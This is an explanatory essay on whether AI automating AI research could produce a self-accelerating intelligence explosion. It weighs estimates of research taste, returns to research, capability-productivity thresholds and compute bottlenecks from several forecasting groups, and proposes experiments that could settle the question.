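The loop switches from slowing down to speeding up at about 1.7 standard deviations. The available comparisons, none of which involves choosing experiments, can't show whether the true value is higher or lower. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates a similar slope of about 1.2, with "huge error bars". GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Successive OpenAI reasoning models also each improved by about one standard deviation in coding and mathematics contests. But the training of AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4, and the correlation between human brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6.

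The AI Futures Project ran its model many times with different plausible settings. In 38% of the simulations, improvements in taste alone made successive doublings faster. In the group's previous model, from April 2025, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Most of the change between the two models came from a new estimate of how quickly taste improves, so that estimate largely determines whether the model predicts an explosion.

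Progress can still be very fast without one, because companies keep buying processors. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the group's 33 parameters with eight. It doesn't rely on superhuman taste, yet its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI R&D by late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035.

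There is a little direct evidence about taste. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This supports the ordering reading for taste but doesn't give the slope, because winning more often doesn't show how much more valuable the resulting experiments were.

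### The arithmetic of returns to research

Many forecasters summarise how quickly research gets harder in one number, called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort by people and AI to date doubles. This differs from Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which concerned how much design capacity a more intelligent system gains.

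Cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for efficiency to double. If r is 1.2, that factor is about 1.78. Suppose AI does all the research, and AI that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much effort per month. The supply of effort then grows faster than the requirement, so each doubling takes about 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, the factor is about 2.7, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes six months in both of these cases and at the dividing line, r = 1.

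| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in cumulative effort needed per doubling | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Third doubling | 10.9 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 55 months. That's impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but a thousandfold gain could happen before then.

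The most important assumption is that research effort rises in proportion to AI efficiency. The usual justification is that a company could run twice as many AI researchers on the same processors if each needed half as much computing. But twice as many researchers may not do twice as much research, because they may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experiments or for the next model to finish training. Research effort could also grow faster than assumed as AI becomes more capable, because a smarter researcher may find things that no number of weaker ones would.

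Forecasters can replace the assumption with a second number, s, where each doubling of efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^s. The loop speeds up when r × s is greater than 1, so if r is 1.2, s must be above 0.83. The link between general capability and design skill is part of s. The simplest calculations set s to 1, which means each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort.

### Evidence that r is above 1

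In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the loop could plausibly sustain itself. They compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If progress stays steady, r is roughly the first growth rate divided by the second.

Eth and Davidson gathered estimates of how long it takes to halve the computing AI needs for the same performance. The figures were about 15 months for image recognition, 4 to 6 months for translation and 8 months for training language models. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though that partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on about six months for language models and concluded that efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which puts r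 above 1.

The estimate of r depends heavily on how one counts research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort doubles every eight, r is 1.33. If effort doubles every four months, r is 0.67. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting staff and processors at AI companies leaves out academic research. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were above 1, but the ranges were too wide to settle whether r is above 1.

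Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis include diminishing returns, since researchers find the easy ideas first, and bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes. Evidence from other industries supports the first objection. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

Diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency still takes more effort than the last, but the effort AI supplies grows faster than the effort required. Unlike the products of past industries, such as crops, AI can also carry out the research that improves it. The objection does show that AI that can design AI doesn't automatically lead to an explosion. Whether returns diminish too quickly for one has to be measured. Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss because they could lower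 s just as AI takes over more of the work.

### How much an ECI point would have to add

Cunningham and colleagues tie the question to the ECI. In their model, progress speeds up without extra people or processors if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the returns to research, r
- the proportional rise in research effort from each additional ECI point
- the number of ECI points gained per unit of growth in efficiency, measured as a natural logarithm

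They take r to be 1, because the best-known estimate is that efficiency triples each year, and research inputs have grown at roughly the same rate. Epoch AI's data suggest about 6.5 for the last quantity, which means a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 ECI points. For progress to accelerate, the middle quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a new model that scores one ECI point higher than its predecessor has to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

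Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clearly established benefit. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. The loop would then have a strength of about 0.56, a little over half the strength required.

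This probably overstates the strength of the feedback loop, because the fourfold figure has the usual weaknesses of staff estimates and measures personal productivity, not the company's total research output.

Averaging may hide a recent rise, though. Suppose the first 12 of those points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The gain per point would have risen from 6% to 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

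The threshold is also uncertain. Their paper lists another estimate that includes improvements beyond pretraining, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. With research inputs still tripling each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster now, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

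In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose". They say the most uncertain relationship in their model is the effect of more capable AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress. Speedruns and post-training tests try to measure this effect on a small scale.

In this model, only abilities that help with AI research feed the loop, so the loop could accelerate while broader abilities improve at the old pace. A burst of faster progress could end early if AI improved only some parts of the training process. For example, a kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, however skilled its designer.

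### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam is more sceptical, and estimated in October 2026 that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to improve very quickly, and eventually without human help, but doesn't expect it to set off an explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

The argument relies partly on OpenAI's account of its own research. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold and engineers shipped about seven times as much code, but researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments as their 2025 average. Naam sees this as sharply diminishing returns to AI labour.

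The numbers fit that interpretation, but they also fit a shortage of processors. If researchers were already using all the available computing power, they couldn't run many more experiments however much help they had. They might still choose better experiments, but a count of experiments wouldn't show that. In the AI Futures model, most of the predicted acceleration comes from choosing better experiments.

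Different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers today could explain much of the gap between the two estimates. Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. With their other values unchanged, the formula gives that strength if AI multiplies research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 ECI points, instead of by four. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, mostly within or near that lower range. So someone who accepts the formula but distrusts the fourfold figure can still reach an estimate close to Naam's.

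Fast progress alone doesn't settle the dispute, even the rough doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR found. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why using a "reproduction number", like the one used for epidemics. Above 1, an improvement in AI leads to larger improvements in later development cycles, and below 1 its effect fades. A very productive company can advance quickly with a number below 1, and a slow one can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Telling these cases apart would require tracking how much each improvement contributes to the next.

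Expert opinion is also divided, and the best survey is now old. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed people on month-long open-ended research projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts raised theirs only to 20.5%.

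### Whether processors would hold research back

An AI company can copy its AI researchers far more easily than it can obtain new processors. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of computing, a thousand times as many researchers will mostly be waiting in a queue. Economists describe this with a formula that combines computing K and labour L:

research output = (⅔K^ρ + ⅓L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights reflect an assumption that computing gets two-thirds of research spending. The value of ρ determines how well labour can replace computing. The table shows what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and computing stays the same.

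| How well labour replaces computing | Research output grows | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 334 times | None |
| Partly (ρ close to 0) | 10 times | None |
| Slightly less well (ρ = −0.155, the AI Futures model's median) | 4.9 times | 13.7 times |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

In the second row, output grows only with the cube root of labour, so s is one third and the loop sustains itself only if r is above 3. Researchers at Epoch AI found that this adjustment brought all their central estimates below the threshold. In the last two rows, the loop must eventually stall unless something lets the same amount of computing produce more.

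In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same experiment. A fixed set of processors can run many more small experiments than it could ten years ago, but fewer at the scale of the latest models, because those models have grown enormously.

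Forethought thinks this limit can be avoided. With more efficient algorithms, experiments need less computing, so the same processors can run more of them, and training runs can get shorter too. The AI Futures Project adds that a company with abundant AI labour could move into research that needs less computing. Better research taste also helps researchers learn more from each experiment.

The workaround is much weaker if researchers have to test ideas at full scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements therefore seem to help only when a lot of computing power is used.

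Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 has no further effect unless T also increases.

However, the historical pattern may not reflect a fixed law. Companies have been increasing their computing power for years, so they have had reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If processors became scarce, they might find new methods that work well at smaller scales.

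Computing power also won't stay fixed in practice, because better AI brings in money for more processors. This wider feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone couldn't, but its speed would depend on factories, power supplies and financing.

### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI argued that further analysis of the same historical data would add little, and proposed experiments instead. One experiment would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. If those with a tenth of the processors made nearly as much progress as the others, computing would be a weaker bottleneck than many sceptics believe.

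Another experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in progressively larger ones. A third would vary the algorithm and the training data separately to find out how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, better algorithms alone may not sustain the feedback loop.

Gundlach and colleagues partly answer the question of scale, but their work doesn't show what researchers would discover if computing stopped growing. No published experiment seems to have randomised the computing budgets of frontier researchers. In September 2026, the data that Cunningham and colleagues wanted from AI companies still included results from a trial that randomly varies both labour and computing, which they acknowledged would be expensive.

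They suggest two cheaper versions. A company could use AI agents in place of the human researchers, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. The survey would be easy to run but would share the weaknesses of other staff estimates.

The version with agents could build on existing speedruns. Researchers could give many copies of one model the same program to improve, randomly vary the number of processors each copy gets, and repeat the test with a more capable model. If the better model made more progress on the same processors, that would show how far design skill can make up for scarce computing power. Because the test would train small models, the result might not hold for experiments that work only at the scale of a frontier model.
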